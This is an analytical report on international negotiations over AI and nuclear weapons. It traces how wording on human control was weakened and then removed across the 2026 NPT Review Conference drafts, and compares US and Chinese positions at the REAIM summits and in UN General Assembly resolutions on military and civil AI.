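| Rev.1, paragraph 60 | 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Measures to reduce the risks, with examples; AI singled out |
| Rev.2, paragraph 59 | 17 May | The same, but "full and effective" | AI still singled out; examples gone; benefits added |
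| Rev.3 | 21 May | None | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4 | 22 May | None | Discussions on risks and benefits |

The AI language grew stronger at first. Several states complained that the zero draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems, and Rev.1 named AI in response. It also welcomed the statements on human control that nuclear-weapon states had made, and called for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among all members. Some delegations had wanted an explicit requirement that the nuclear-weapon states ensure human control over decisions on nuclear use, but Rev.1 called for human control without saying who had to maintain it.

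Even the strongest version of the paragraph went little further on human control than what Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. It covered decisions to use nuclear weapons but not the surrounding steps, which the 2022 Western paper had included.

The examples of risk went further. One was the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, where both depend on the same equipment. If a satellite that warns of nuclear attack also guides conventional operations, an enemy might disable it to win a conventional battle, and the owner might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. The other was interference in communications and command and control, which was the closest the conference came to the proposed ban on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems.

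Rev.2 changed "effective" to "full and effective" and deleted both examples. The deletion mattered more, because the examples at least identified two problems to discuss, while stronger adjectives do little when nobody has defined human control. Rev.2 also added a reference to the potential benefits of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. The three Western nuclear powers had complained in the General Assembly that resolution 80/23 contained too little about benefits, but nobody has reported who asked for this addition.

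In Rev.3, Viet cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and removed every explicit mention of human control (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). All that remained on the subject was one item in a list of topics for risk reduction. The list was also weaker, because Rev.3 called on the nuclear-weapon states to "explore voluntary measures", whereas Rev.2 had called on them to agree to measures that would prevent nuclear war. Rev.3 also added that no single approach suits everyone. The five states could have met this request by holding one seminar on emerging technologies, without discussing nuclear command.

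Rev.4 kept the item on emerging technologies. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that Rev.4 had more developed wording on crisis communications and contacts between militaries than the initial draft. A channel for AI incidents would have fitted under those headings. But if the conference had adopted Rev.4, it would have said less about human control than China and the United States had already told each other in Lima.

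### Who wanted more, and who objected

Support for wording on human control was unusually broad. According to Sethi and Samudra, the Non-Aligned Movement, which speaks for most developing countries at the conference, endorsed some version of it, as did Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. South Korea relies on American nuclear protection, while Mexico was the main sponsor of resolution 80/23, so the support came from both sides of the usual divide over nuclear deterrence.

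Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, whereas in the General Assembly it had called such declarations premature because their terms had no agreed meaning. Russia could point out that its own report to the conference already promised a decisive role for human judgement, and that other nuclear-weapon states had made similar promises. But the paragraph took those promises into account and called for discussions to build confidence in them.

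InDepthNews (2026) reported that only Russia had opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts, which would mean that neither China nor the United States spoke against it in the open sessions. The published accounts of the conference don't record either country saying anything about the paragraph. Both spoke repeatedly on 18 May, but on other subjects, and the reading stopped 45 paragraphs before the AI language.

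The two governments' other remarks are only weak evidence of whether either wanted the wording on human control removed. On the last day the American delegate said that the United States had been prepared to join a consensus on Rev.4. That shows Washington could accept a text without the wording, but not that it had wanted it removed. China supported practical measures to prevent nuclear war, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). It also showed that it was willing to object publicly to wording it disliked, when it criticised a paragraph on multilateral arms control that resembled the American proposal for five-power talks it had refused.

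China also had less reason to dislike this paragraph than it had to dislike resolution 80/23. In the General Assembly, it had complained that the resolution touched on nuclear command systems. The sentence on human control in Rev.1 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China had already accepted human control over that decision in Lima. The example about interference in command and control might have worried China, and that phrase had been removed four days later. But this is a guess, and either government could have raised objections in a private meeting with Viet.

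### How "any use" became "nuclear war"

Later drafts weakened other language on nuclear risk besides that on human control. The 2010 Review Conference, the last to adopt a substantive outcome, expressed concern about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. The zero draft and Rev.1 repeated the phrase. Sethi and Samudra record that a later draft changed it to "the use" and that the last draft, in the early hours of 22 May, referred to "nuclear war".

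The new phrase covers less. If a country fired one low-yield weapon at an airfield and its enemy did not respond in kind, that would plainly be a use of nuclear weapons, but a government could argue that it was not a nuclear war. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the change made some nuclear use implicitly acceptable. That seems too strong, because expressing concern about nuclear war does not imply approval of more limited nuclear use. Still, the draft would no longer have condemned the consequences of a single strike. Mexico told the closing session that the evidence of those consequences comes from the two bombs dropped in 1945 and from thousands of tests, and none of it from a nuclear war.

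The United States and France objected in this case. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation suggested during the second week that not every potential use of nuclear weapons would have catastrophic humanitarian consequences. On 15 May, France said it could not accept references to the humanitarian or environmental consequences of nuclear use, which it considered inconsistent with the treaty's preamble. The preamble refers to nuclear war, so the final wording moved towards the French position.

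Two nuclear-weapon states publicly attacked the humanitarian wording, and it survived in a narrower form. Human control had one reported opponent and disappeared. Several other paragraphs help to explain the difference:

| Subject | Known objections from nuclear-weapon states | Result in Rev.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Russia | Removed |
| Humanitarian consequences | France and the United States | Kept, but narrowed to nuclear war |
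| No first use of nuclear weapons | Russia and the United States | Removed |
| Test-ban treaty | United States | Kept |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | France and the United States | Kept |
| "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | None reported | Kept, and moved from the preamble to the operative part |

Past agreement seems to have protected some of this language. Earlier Review Conferences had endorsed the test-ban treaty by consensus, and all five nuclear-weapon states had signed the sentence about nuclear war in 2022, so delegations could argue that they were only asking governments to repeat what they had already said. But no Review Conference had adopted the principle of human control, and although all five states had affirmed it in some form, they had never done so together.

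The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons doesn't fit this explanation, since no nuclear-armed state accepts it and it dates from 2017, after the last successful Review Conference. But its many committed members would probably have fought hard to keep a mention of it. Human control had broad support, but perhaps no state would have accepted or rejected the document mainly because of it. A president who needs to cut half his paragraphs in a few days is likely to start with those that one powerful state opposes and no large group insists on.

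### Was human control a bargaining chip?

The nuclear-armed states had refused Mexico's resolution the previous autumn, and months later they would not accept even a softer formulation. Sethi and Samudra take this as a sign that these states are withholding a commitment to human control as a bargaining chip for later talks. A simpler explanation for the loss of the paragraph is that Russia objected and the conference ran out of time.

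Russia may have had silent support from others among the five nuclear-weapon states in weakening the text. Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from New York, write that the five worked together to remove provisions that would have committed them to specific steps on the number and role of their nuclear weapons. One state's opposition also did not automatically remove a paragraph, since the test-ban and prohibition treaties stayed in the text over American objections. The three Western powers had asked the 2022 conference to endorse their own, broader promise on human control, but there is no report of them defending the weaker wording in 2026.

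But states can share a reluctance to accept commitments without planning to trade them. A government that wants something in return for an assurance of human control has to withhold that assurance until somebody makes an offer. France, Russia and the United States had each just included one in their national reports without asking for anything. They could still be withholding a joint commitment, which would be worth more, but nobody has reported an offer to trade one. Sethi and Samudra name only Russia as objecting, but attribute the refusal to the nuclear-armed states as a group.

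The claim is more plausible for Russia alone. In the General Assembly, Russia wanted states with nuclear weapons to discuss AI as part of wider talks on strategic stability, where human control would be one of several subjects and Russia could get something in return for a concession on it. It could have wanted the subject kept out of a document that offered it nothing in exchange for similar reasons. It might equally have objected because it dislikes the vocabulary, or because it does not want questions about Perimeter, its automated system for ensuring retaliation. The only word reported from its objection, "unnecessary", fits all of these explanations.

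Viet removed the human control wording the day before the conference ended, so it was no longer awaiting discussion when time ran out. The same revision halved the document and deleted the language on New START, the expired US–Russian arms treaty. Shortage of time did contribute, because the slow reading left little opportunity to press Russia for an alternative or to find out whether it would have blocked a consensus over the sentence. The best explanation is probably that Russia's objection marked the paragraph as a problem, the pressure to shorten the text made it easy to cut, and no other nuclear-weapon state tried hard enough to save it. This could have happened without a joint strategy, though the evidence doesn't rule one out.

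This is the clearest support so far for the claim that wider forums weaken texts. The consensus rule let one objector threaten the whole document, so for a president seeking agreement, keeping a sentence with broad support was not worth the risk. But the wide membership had helped earlier, when pressure from non-nuclear states got AI named in Rev.1. The case offers almost no evidence on whether China is more willing to make commitments in multilateral settings, because China took no known position on the paragraph.

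### The dispute that sank the document

The dispute over Iran predated any draft. On the first morning, the United States objected to Iran's election as one of the conference's vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post held by 35 states. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) reports that the American delegation apparently wanted to demand a vote, which could have derailed the conference. Other states persuaded it to dissociate itself from the decision instead.

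The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again in February and March 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Each side wanted the outcome document to record the other's conduct. On 18 May Britain proposed a sentence recalling the agency's finding. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on Iran's programme and express grave concern about the attacks. China blamed the crisis on the two attacks and on one country's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, meaning the United States. Iran said the two paragraphs about it should simply be deleted. Canada, which wanted stronger language, warned that Viet's attempt at balance was already close to the least it could accept.

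Viet kept shortening the passage. In Rev.4 it was a single paragraph, number 15, and the only one in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed on. It ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft no longer included earlier wording about the attacks.

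On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put the document forward. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that a president can formally table a draft to make the remaining objectors block it in public. Here the objector would have been Iran or the United States, depending on the wording. Viet said afterwards that he wanted to remain neutral and that nobody had blocked consensus because he had never asked for a decision. The American delegate nevertheless blamed Iran for holding the other members hostage.

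Other disagreements might also have stopped the document. The last round of cuts removed references to North Korea's weapons programme and to the safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, apparently at Russia's insistence. This upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the conference adopted what was left.

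### What this means for an AI paragraph

Even if Russia had dropped its objection and Rev.4 had kept the sentence on human control, the conference would still have ended without adopting it, because states disagreed over paragraph 15, which dealt with Iranian inspections and American bombing. No concession on AI by China, the United States or Russia could have resolved that disagreement.

This was the third review conference in a row to fail. In 2015 the obstacle was a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. An AI paragraph in the final draft at any of the three conferences would have been lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

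An advantage of combining many subjects in one document is that a government may accept a paragraph it dislikes to get the rest. The United States was ready to join Rev.4 even though it contained the test-ban language it had tried to remove. Russia could likewise accept a sentence on human control if it wanted something else in the text badly enough. But this only works if the conference adopts the document, and no review conference has adopted one since 2010.

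An attempt on the last day to adopt part of the main document as a separate decision, which would be the obvious remedy for the AI language, also failed. The American delegation proposed adopting only paragraphs 37 to 43, on improving the review process. Japan supported the idea, Russia opposed it, and China replied that picking out one part of the package was not feasible. Viet found no consensus.

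Those paragraphs would have given other members a way to question the nuclear-weapon states about human control. In Rev.3, they gave each of the five states its own session at Review Conferences, where the other members could discuss its national report. The UN's disarmament office would collect questions in advance. A delegation could have asked Russia which steps its "decisive role" for human judgement covered, or the United States why its report had dropped the words "all actions critical to". Rev.4 had already weakened this procedure by limiting it to the next review cycle, moving it to a "private plenary" and dropping the requirement for an interactive discussion.

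A separate decision on AI might have a better chance of being adopted if its sponsors proposed it before the main negotiations became difficult. By the last day, any state that agrees to adopt one part of the package separately gives up its leverage over the rest. The decision would still need consensus, so Russia could block it at any stage.

States that support human control could instead issue a joint statement at the conference, since only the signatories would have to agree to it. Japan said that 116 countries had joined one on disarmament education in 2026. A similar statement on human control could use the full wording of Rev.1, but it would have the same weakness as resolution 80/23 if the nuclear-weapon states did not join. The next chance to adopt the language for all members is the 2031 Review Conference, after preparatory sessions in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

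## The military AI summits and the General Assembly's military AI resolutions

Governments can decline to endorse the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but they can't block them the way Russia could at the Review Conference. The United States and China both endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the summits, also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The United States went from voting yes to voting no there, while China has apparently voted yes.

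### The Hague, 2023

The first summit brought together about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The Call to Action issued there (REAIM, 2023) has 25 short paragraphs, most of which recognise a problem or invite somebody to study it. In the firmest paragraph, the participants promise to try to keep people "responsible and accountable" for the decisions they make with military AI. Another paragraph reiterates the importance of human oversight, but the document does not mention nuclear weapons.

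Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. A navy could let software fire a ship's missiles with nobody able to intervene, and still hold the captain responsible for the result.

The principle wasn't new to China or the United States either. Both take part, with Russia, in a group of government experts on autonomous weapons that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the group agreed by consensus that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) also describes how slowly the group has moved from that principle to a definition. By 2025, after more than ten years of talks, most members supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan thought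 the laws of war already require such control, the United States disagreed, and India and Israel had reservations about the term. A shared definition of human control for nuclear weapons, as Jiang proposes, would probably raise similar disputes.

### Did China endorse the first document?

Published accounts disagree on whether China joined the Call to Action. Saalman (2026) writes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that China and India both refrained from joining. Two 2026 newspaper reports, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* and The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, also leave China out of the backers of the earlier documents.

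The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including China and the United States. Accounts from the time match the list. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. The two newspapers describe the first two summits in a single sentence, as if both had produced the same "blueprint", so they may have mistakenly applied China's absence from Seoul to The Hague as well. Saalman is right about India, which is not on the list.

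China therefore joined the summits and then left. Even in 2023, it recommended working through the United Nations, while the United States presented its own framework, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. The American framework became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The South China Morning Post reported in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined it, including many American allies but not China.

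### The nuclear sentence in the Seoul Blueprint

The second document, the Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024), is more specific. It names uses of AI that deserve particular attention, including decision support in combat and cyber operations. Its fifth paragraph is mainly about keeping anyone from using AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but it ends by calling for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

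This is the broad wording of the 2022 Western paper with a softer verb. The three Western nuclear powers said they "will maintain" human control, whereas the Blueprint invites governments and others to stress that maintaining it is "especially crucial". The Blueprint doesn't say who has to maintain control, and it adds a final clause that protects the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 states in support of the Blueprint. Saalman gives 63, perhaps because more joined later. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), citing the ministry, lists the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan among them. Pakistan is the most interesting because it is a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT and had no part in the 2022 paper. A year later it abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23,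 on AI in nuclear command systems, partly because the resolution left out other military uses of AI. The Blueprint covers those uses as well.

The Seoul summit kept the scope of the 2022 nuclear promise and gained the support of another nuclear-armed state, though its text used a weaker verb. This counts against the claim that wider forums always weaken a text. The organisers could keep the broad scope because they did not need China, Russia or India to agree.

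### Why China stayed out of Seoul

China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministerial dialogue, but chose not to support the document. About 30 other attending governments also didn't support it, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). China doesn't appear to have publicly given a reason, so explanations of its decision are inferences from its conduct elsewhere.

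The nuclear sentence is an obvious possible reason that China did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, China accepted human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, not over the steps surrounding it, and in 2025 it complained that resolution 80/23 touched on nuclear command systems. A less obvious possible reason is paragraph 19 of the Blueprint, which acknowledges the American-led Political Declaration. Beijing may not have wanted to endorse a document that gave this declaration some standing. China may also have preferred to work through the United Nations, as it had in The Hague.

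The 2026 summit's document contains neither the nuclear sentence nor any mention of the Political Declaration, but China still didn't endorse it, which makes China's preference for the United Nations look more important. However, the 2026 document also contains more demands in other areas, so China may have had new reasons to stay out. We think the nuclear sentence was probably enough to keep China out in 2024, though not the only reason.

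### A Coruña, 2026

The third summit took place on 4–5 February 2026, several months late. Its document, the Pathways to Action from REAIM (2026), is mostly about putting the earlier principles into practice. It calls on governments to test systems against defined uses, keep audit trails, name a responsible official and train operators before a system enters service.

Nuclear weapons are absent, as they were in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026) compares the document with the final report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government announced at the first summit. In September 2025 the commission recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. Harjani and Liu find it unsurprising that the summit didn't adopt this, since nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their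 arsenals.

This explains well why there was no treaty proposal, but less well why the 2026 document omits the 2024 sentence. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan accepted that sentence in Seoul, and all three endorsed the 2026 document. France and the United Kingdom had also repeated their own version of the promise in the General Assembly three months before the 2026 summit.

A more likely reason is that the summit's supporters had just divided over the subject. Austria had sponsored resolution 80/23, Australia and Switzerland had voted for it, Japan had abstained, and France and the United Kingdom had voted against it. All six endorsed the Pathways to Action, whose list of recent UN developments includes two General Assembly resolutions on military AI but leaves out 80/23. The organisers may also have hoped that leaving nuclear weapons out of the text would keep the United States or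 bring back China, but it did neither.

Some of the remaining text is relevant to nuclear risk. The document says AI decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and makes no exception for nuclear forces. A program that ranks a president's options after a missile warning is such a system. However, the document lets the degree of human involvement vary with context, so each government can decide how closely a person must check the program's ranking.

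It also suggests considering crisis-communication arrangements to reduce unintended escalation, which would be similar to the proposed channel for AI incidents. It recommends mechanisms for reporting incidents, which Triolo thinks each government needs at home before it can usefully warn another. These suggestions are voluntary, and the United States and China, the two governments that most need such a channel, did not endorse them.

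### Who left between 2023 and 2026

Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration on the day. Harjani and Liu counted 40 signatories by late February, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, and the only nuclear-armed states on it are France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan.

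The losses went well beyond the United States and China. Of the 57 names on the official Dutch list from 2023, 24 are missing from the official Spanish list from 2026, while 12 countries have joined. The missing include Malaysia, Qatar and Rwanda, but also Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are NATO members bordering Russia and close US allies.

Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that several delegates at the summit blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, which had left some governments uncertain and hesitant to sign joint texts. Poland and the Baltic states may therefore not have wanted to join a military document that Washington had avoided. They may instead want fewer limits on their own weapons while Russia is a threat. Poland's abstention on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons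 in December 2025 fits this second explanation slightly better.

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told reporters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The organisers made most of the text more specific and lost supporters, whereas a conference under the consensus rule would probably have kept everyone by cutting the specifics. Harjani and Liu add that the summits lost momentum because of the delay. They found no sign of a host for a fourth, and suggest that any future summit should work on practical safeguards instead of another document.

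### The same sponsors in the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea had opened a second route in 2024. The General Assembly passed their first resolution, 79/239, on 24 December, asking Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. He received 49 submissions, only 31 of them from member states. Seventy-three states had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons, so many governments may not yet have had a position on the wider subject.

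In a June 2025 report, Guterres urged all nine nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. This proposal is as narrow as the Lima sentence but addressed to more states. He also recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The report recorded a complaint that initiatives outside the United Nations, such as the REAIM summits, risk fragmenting the discussion and undermining more inclusive work.

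The follow-up, resolution 80/58, went part of the way towards such a process. It scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to every government and to companies, academics and civil society. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the General Assembly that autumn. As of early December 2026, neither the outcome of the exchanges nor a third resolution from the sponsors has been confirmed.

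The Arms Control Association gives the First Committee's vote on the draft as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will gives 163 in favour but agrees on the other two figures. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted the text by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia had asked for separate votes on parts of the text or on the whole, but none of the 14 paragraphs put to a separate vote drew more than four votes against. Resolution 80/23, which is about nuclear command systems rather than military AI in general, had far less support, with 118 votes on the same day.

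Bruun and colleagues name every state that voted against resolution 80/58 or abstained, and China is not among them. China almost certainly voted yes rather than missing the vote, since it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution the same day.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
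| Resolution 79/239 on military AI | December 2024 | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI | December 2025 | No | Almost certainly yes |
| Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | No | Abstained |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### Why the United States changed its vote

The American delegation said in 2025 that resolution 80/58 risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That greatly exaggerates what is in the text, which sets up three days of informal talks and a summary, and can't bind anyone.

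The objection is more reasonable as a prediction. The 2024 resolution, which the United States supported, asked only for views. Those views led to a report that recommended a standing process, and the next resolution scheduled a meeting. Bruun and colleagues themselves see the exchanges as a possible step towards the process Guterres wanted. A government that opposes any such process has some reason to object before the process has a staff and a budget. But it could also have attended the exchanges and argued against going further. The United States had no veto, and its no vote did not stop the exchanges.

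The change of administration probably explains most of the shift. The United States also changed its vote on autonomous weapons from yes in 2024 to no in 2025, and Bruun and colleagues list the new administration among the likely reasons. The Arms Control Association connects the vote on resolution 80/58 to Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. If the United States had objected mainly to the new meeting in Geneva, it would have had less reason to turn against the autonomous weapons resolution, which scheduled no new talks.

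### Which government do wide forums lose?

On military AI in general, the United States now resists new texts more than China does. Within 17 months, it went from endorsing the Seoul document to opposing or avoiding every new text in the table. China had left the summits earlier, but it stayed with the majority in the General Assembly even when Russia voted no. China can evidently tolerate a public difference with Russia over military AI when most of the world is on its side.

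China's vote required little of it, however. Resolution 80/58 called for China to attend a discussion, while endorsing the Seoul document would have meant affirming human control over the processes that inform a nuclear decision. When Mexico brought similar nuclear content to the General Assembly, China abstained. Working through the United Nations seems to make a general text on military AI acceptable to China, but it has not been enough to win China's support for human control of the whole nuclear command system.

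The summits give little support to the idea that China joins broad forums that don't include every UN member. It endorsed only the least demanding of the three documents. China also passed up an easy chance to present itself as the more responsible power when the United States was absent from A Coruña. This suggests that American influence over the texts doesn't fully explain its reluctance, though American allies still made up much of the list of endorsers.

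The American withdrawal is harder to interpret as a rejection of human control, because Washington has since stated the principle in its own report to the 2026 Review Conference and, by Bessent's account, directly to Beijing. But it seems unwilling to support a multilateral process that might develop the principle into rules.

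## Civil AI at the United Nations and the differing aims of China and the United States

The United States and China have each let the other lead on civil AI in the General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it did the same with a Chinese one on helping developing countries build and use the technology. In May the two countries had held official AI talks in Geneva, which by Sullivan's account produced no significant results. The resolutions are therefore the best evidence that Washington and Beijing can accept the same text in a wider forum when they can't in a bilateral meeting. But they leave out military AI and require almost nothing, and the cooperation behind them didn't last. By September 2026 the United States was rejecting UN governance of AI outright, while China wanted the UN to be the main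 channel for it.

### The paired resolutions of 2024

The American text, resolution 78/265, was the Assembly's first on AI. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, it promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to speed up progress towards the UN's 2030 development goals. Tying safety to development gave poorer countries a reason to support the text and brought it close to China's own main theme.

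The Chinese text, resolution 78/311, is the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It reaffirms the American resolution in its preamble and repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the paragraphs that follow. Its subject is capacity-building, meaning help with infrastructure, training, research and money so that a country can develop and use AI itself. The preamble mentions risks from badly designed or malicious systems only briefly. It also states that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes", a limit the American resolution shares.

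Like all General Assembly resolutions, neither is binding, and the Chinese text uses mild verbs. Six of its fifteen operative paragraphs begin with "calls upon" and five with "encourages". Its firmest instruction is for the secretary-general to report, without extra budget, on the difficulties that developing countries face.

Suppose Zambia's government asks an American company for a powerful model at a price it can afford. The resolution encourages developed countries to transfer technology, but "on mutually agreed terms". If the company refuses, neither it nor Washington has gone against the text.

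Two of the resolution's paragraphs concern current disagreements between the governments. Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China could cite this against American export controls on advanced chips, and China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) featured the phrase in its opening sentence. But the paragraph doesn't mention export controls, and the United States could answer that the resolution doesn't cover controls it imposes for military reasons.

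Paragraph 12 supports a "central and coordinating role" for the United Nations, but only in international development cooperation. Chinese diplomats now ask for a much broader UN role in AI governance. Negotiators may have cut broader wording during the four rounds of consultations that Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) describes, or China may never have proposed it.

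The sponsor lists only partly settle whether China and the United States co-sponsored each other's resolutions, as is usually reported. China is missing from the first printed version of the American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which lists Côte d'Ivoire directly after Chile. Governments can add their names later, and the total eventually passed 120, so China may well have joined. For the Chinese resolution, Xinhua counted more than 140 co-sponsors, but the adopted text lists none. Neither government blocked the other's resolution. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records that the American text passed without a vote, and Xinhua says the Chinese one passed by consensus.

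### China's case for the United Nations

Chinese diplomats base their position on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the initiative set the course for governing AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). In 2025, China followed the initiative with an action plan and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The arguments in Chinese speeches at the UN have changed little since.

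China's most basic argument is that states are equal. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) also reports that he objected to a few countries imposing their rules on others. In July 2026 Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, extended the point to trade. EIN Presswire's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), a release about his speech, reports that he defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being forced to take sides.

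*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026), the UN's release for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, says that countries with advanced AI sectors have mostly shaped the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. But China also has an advanced AI sector, so a forum that actually gave every state an equal voice would reduce Chinese influence as well as American.

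The second theme is development, which usually takes up more of the speech than risk does. Fu has a regular platform for it in the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, where he spoke in May 2026 about AI's importance for the UN's development goals (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). China also made development the main theme of its World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. EIN Presswire's *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and the "unfair distribution of power", and for capacity-building to have a prominent place in AI governance.

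Chinese officials return to the complaint about export controls throughout, though they seldom name the United States. On 24 November 2026 Fu asked the Security Council to protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he warned against "overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers, and inciting bloc confrontation". From Beijing's point of view, when the United States withholds chips from China and then proposes joint rules on AI safety, it is asking China to accept limits from the government that is holding it back. At the UN, China can at least raise both the controls and the risks of AI in the same speech, before an audience that includes many other countries with little access to advanced AI.

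China is more cautious about military AI. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, it promises that people will take ultimate responsibility for weapons, but the Chinese resolution excludes military AI, as do the UN's new civil bodies. China therefore works most confidently in the UN forums that have the least to do with nuclear command.

### Other explanations for the same preference

China may prefer the UN because it wants the support of developing countries, which have most of the votes in the General Assembly. The best evidence comes from the consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, so China's agenda is close to what other governments say they want. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand came to Shanghai in July 2026,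 as did Guterres. But this evidence would look the same if China simply meant what it said about development, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

A related explanation is that China wants to shape the rules while they are still open, and to sell its products. In September 2026 Fu told the Security Council that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and he invited more countries to join. He also called for countries to align their governance rules and technical standards (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). China had little need to promote a separate organisation if it only wanted the UN to be the main channel, though a government can support both, and the new body may confine itself to training and research. Its members, budget and voting rules will be better evidence of its purpose than speeches,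 but they remain unconfirmed.

China has a commercial interest in a rule that every country may choose its own AI supplier. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* notes that Chinese AI products have gained users around the world, partly because they can cost less than American ones. China's support for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, serves the same interest, although many developing countries want such models for their own reasons.

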